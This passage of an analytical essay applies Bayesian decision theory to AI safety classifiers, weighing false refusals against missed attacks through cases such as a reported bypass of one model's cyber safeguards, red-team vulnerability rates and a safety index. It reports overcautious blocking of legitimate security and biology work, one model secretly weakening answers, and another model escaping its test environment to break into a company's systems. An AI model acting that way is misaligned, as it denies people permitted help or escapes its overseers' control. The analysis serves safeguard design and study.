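| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150% | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

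The saving in computation is large, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 points reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Against that figure, refusals fell by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's vulnerability rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 queries. If the system were as vulnerable as the older design, and discoveries were independent, red-teamers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

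Some of the refused requests were presumably malicious, so 0.05% is an upper limit on false refusals as a share of traffic. Real traffic in this field also appears to differ from the running example. If one request in 1,000 sought help with such weapons, a system that refused one in 2,000 would miss at least half of those requests.

### Thresholds tuned on clean traffic

Both teams chose their thresholds by limiting refusals on ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that detected the most attacks while staying under several caps. One cap limited extra false refusals to 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations. Classical hypothesis testing similarly fixes the rate of one error and minimises the other.

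A cap removes the need to state a prior. With c and L as the losses from a false refusal and from answering a malicious request, and m as the share of malicious requests, the Bayes policy refuses when the likelihood ratio exceeds

(c / L) × (1 − m) / m.

The running example's cut-off of about 10 would also be right if only one request in 100,000 were malicious and L were 10,000. The operator can therefore choose a cap without deciding how common attackers are or how much harm they do, but the cap still implies a view about the two combined.

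An operator can measure the false refusal rate on clean traffic well because it does not depend on what attackers do. The detection rate varies with their behavior, and fixed test sets generally overstate protection against adaptive attackers. SC Media reported that in Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Fable 5, the safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nothing tried to evade them, but an adaptive automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time. Anthropic said that most of those tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a successful bypass on more realistic ones.

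An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. If a system refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all the refusals fall in a specialist field that accounts for 1% of traffic, it refuses 5% of the requests in that field.

### The Fable 5 bypass

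Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

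According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not state how much more often. Poireault reported the same trade-off in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

A 99% block rate gives less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Anthropic says the model may reveal information in the few cases that aren't blocked, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

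In the running example, such an update adds about 0.001 to the loss per request if it refuses a further 0.1% of harmless requests. It is still justified if at least 1% of attackers would otherwise have used the technique, each causing a loss of 100.

According to Anthropic, the harm from this bypass was much smaller. The Amazon report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce it, including several much weaker ones. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses, published after the redeployment, likewise gives the lowest rating to a bypass that takes attackers no further than their existing tools. If L is close to zero, preventing the harm can hardly justify more false refusals. But the bypass had also led to the suspension of the whole model, and an operator who counts that loss has a reason to block even a nearly harmless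 bypass.

Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which is consistent with the Bayes threshold falling as L rises. Anthropic likewise gave greater cyber capability as its reason for a wide margin on the next version, Fable 5.1. The margin also gives some protection against minor bypasses, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were unlikely to be harmful. A contamination set similarly allows for a limited amount of hostile data.

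Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to a less capable model instead of going unanswered, which reduces the loss from a false refusal. Suppose an honest user who gets the substitute answer loses 0.2 instead of 1, and an attacker gets nothing useful from it. The threshold for suspicious wording in the running example then falls from about 1% to 0.2%. An operator with a good substitute can therefore justify blocking more requests.

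Anthropic also tried a safeguard that users could not see, which weakened Fable 5's answers to requests for help with training frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Secrecy keeps attackers from adapting, so the operator can refuse fewer requests, but it also leaves honest users unsure which answers to trust. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an intense backlash, after which Anthropic made the safeguard visible and said it had made the wrong trade-off.

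### Later figures on false refusals

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.1 followed in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* (Anthropic) says that users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. In early testing, November's Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

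If these reductions compound, cyber blocks fell to about 16% of their earlier level and biology blocks to about 9%. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and in different units. It also published no starting rates, so outsiders can't calculate what share of harmless requests Fable refuses.

A system can block fewer requests because its classifier makes fewer mistakes or because its developer permits more. Fable 5.1 blocked less partly because Anthropic decided to let it look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. If so, Fable 5.2's further reduction in blocks came from a better classifier rather than greater tolerance of risk.

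### What refused users lose

*Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French report from June 2026, says that simple tasks such as analysing code set off Fable 5's filters. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully test the model because it refused prompts or passed them to a weaker one, which happened to every prompt on one benchmark.

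The strongest complaint is that refusals can delay the response to an emergency. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to an openly available model with fewer restrictions delayed the company's response. Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. He also argues that attackers avoid the problem by using models that do not refuse.

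Both points affect the Bayes threshold. A false refusal does more harm during an attack than on an ordinary day, and answering a malicious request does less harm if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Suppose the loss from a false refusal, c, rises from 1 to 10, and the loss from answering a malicious request, L, falls from 100 to 50. The threshold for refusing suspiciously worded requests then rises from about 1% to 17%. Their posterior probability of malice is 3.85%, so the screener should answer them. This adjustment is difficult to apply because anyone can claim to be dealing with an emergency.

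False refusals can also drive away benign users, which makes the remaining refusals look more justified. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that customers of one company, which routes requests among AI models, wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions. In the running example, suppose half of the benign users who send suspicious requests leave while the attackers stay. The posterior for suspicious wording rises from 3.85% to 7.4%. An operator who looked only at that number would conclude that its refusals had become more accurate, even though the number rose only because benign users left.

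### Technical content, stated intent and verified identity

A user's stated purpose can change whether a model refuses a request. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the security company Irregular, describes two prompts that differed only in their stated purpose. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Irregular proposes that screens ignore stated intent and judge the technical content.

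Experts rate each request as low, moderate or high on five factors: its offensive risk, its defensive benefit, how often legitimate users make such requests, how much of an attack the answer would carry out, and how much technical expertise the answer contains. The developer then writes a rule based on the ratings. Irregular's strictest example rule allows answers only to requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Irregular expects that this rule would block many useful requests.

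Equilibrium reasoning supports much of this proposal. Suppose 90% of benign users and 30% of malicious ones say their purpose is defensive. The malicious-to-benign likelihood ratio is 1/3, so the statement is evidence that a user is benign. Once every malicious user learns to say it, the ratio rises to 1.1 and the statement is almost useless. Technical content is harder to disguise, because the attacker needs it. Dritsoula and colleagues similarly found that a defender should flag requests according to what they are worth to an attacker.

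An admission of harmful purpose is still evidence of malice, because an attacker has no reason to make one, so the argument does not justify ignoring stated intent completely. The framework is also limited in practice because experts currently rate requests by hand and consider each prompt without the rest of the conversation or the user's history.

Even perfect ratings of content cannot distinguish a professional who tests a client's security from a criminal who wants the same help. Anthropic classes such work as high-risk dual use, where legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and with what authority. Fable blocks this class. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with a legitimate need can apply for access to Mythos.

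Verification supplies evidence that is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt, and it can make answering suspicious requests the better policy. In the running example, this happens if fewer than about one in 4,000 requests from verified users are malicious. It can also happen even if the malicious share is no lower among verified users, because security professionals often send benign requests that look suspicious. If half of their benign requests look suspicious, the posterior probability that a suspiciously worded request is malicious is 0.16%, well below the threshold.

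### The price of each error in the Safety Index

Anyone who combines the two errors into one score has to decide how much each counts. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index for comparing models. The index draws on five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. It combines the share of harmful requests refused, R, with the share of harmless requests answered, A, in a "refusal-weighted mean". Artificial Analysis includes A because a model that refused everything would otherwise score highest.

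If this is an ordinary weighted average, the score is

wR + (1 − w)A,

where the weight w is above one half. One percentage point of R is then worth w/(1 − w) points of A. Ranking models this way gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss only if

w / (1 − w) = mL / ((1 − m)c).

If one request in 1,000 is malicious, any weight on refusals above one half implies that answering a malicious request is more than 999 times as bad as a false refusal. For the running example's loss of 100, the right weight would be about 9%.

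The choice of weight can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, while another refuses 94% and answers 99%. With an illustrative weight of two thirds on refusing harmful requests, the first scores 96.0 and the second 95.7. With the running example's traffic and a loss of 100, the first model's loss is 0.101 per request and the second's is 0.016.

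A heavy weight on refusals is easier to defend for the harms the index covers, because Artificial Analysis chose harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use, and left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. The index therefore gives little guidance on dual-use security work, which causes many of the complaints about Fable. Artificial Analysis also tests open models without separate safety classifiers, so a company that adds a classifier to one of them could get quite different results.

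### Red teams, updates and priors

Red-teaming resembles the search for a worst case in a minimax rule, since the operator fixes a policy and other people look for the most damaging response. The best attack they find gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and the bound depends on their effort. Nobody in the paid programme run by Cunningham and colleagues found a universal bypass, one that works on all the target questions, for the two-stage system without a probe. Experts outside the programme did find one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

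The number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries averages over all the red team's attempts, so it isn't a worst case either. A single successful method can spread to many attackers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of their safeguards with a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous project. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6%. If one bypass works either at every step or at none, the chance is 60%. This difference is a good reason to treat universal bypasses as the most serious kind.

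Updating a classifier after each discovery resembles the process that Dalvi and colleagues studied, in which attackers and classifiers adapt to each other. Training each new classifier on old attacks as well as new ones can keep attackers from returning to old methods, but it tends to widen the range of blocked requests. False refusals then increase unless the classifier also becomes more precise. The equilibrium policy would require refusing at random, but none of the operators reports doing so.

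None of them documents a set of priors either, or even a single estimate of how many requests are malicious. Their refusals alone cannot show whether they use a set or a single estimate. Suppose a screen refuses a request whose estimated probability of harm is 0.5%. A Bayesian would refuse it if answering a malicious request were more than 199 times as bad as a false refusal. A Gamma-minimax screener would refuse it at a ratio of only 100 if the probability could be as high as 2%. Anthropic's wide safety margin is consistent with both approaches.
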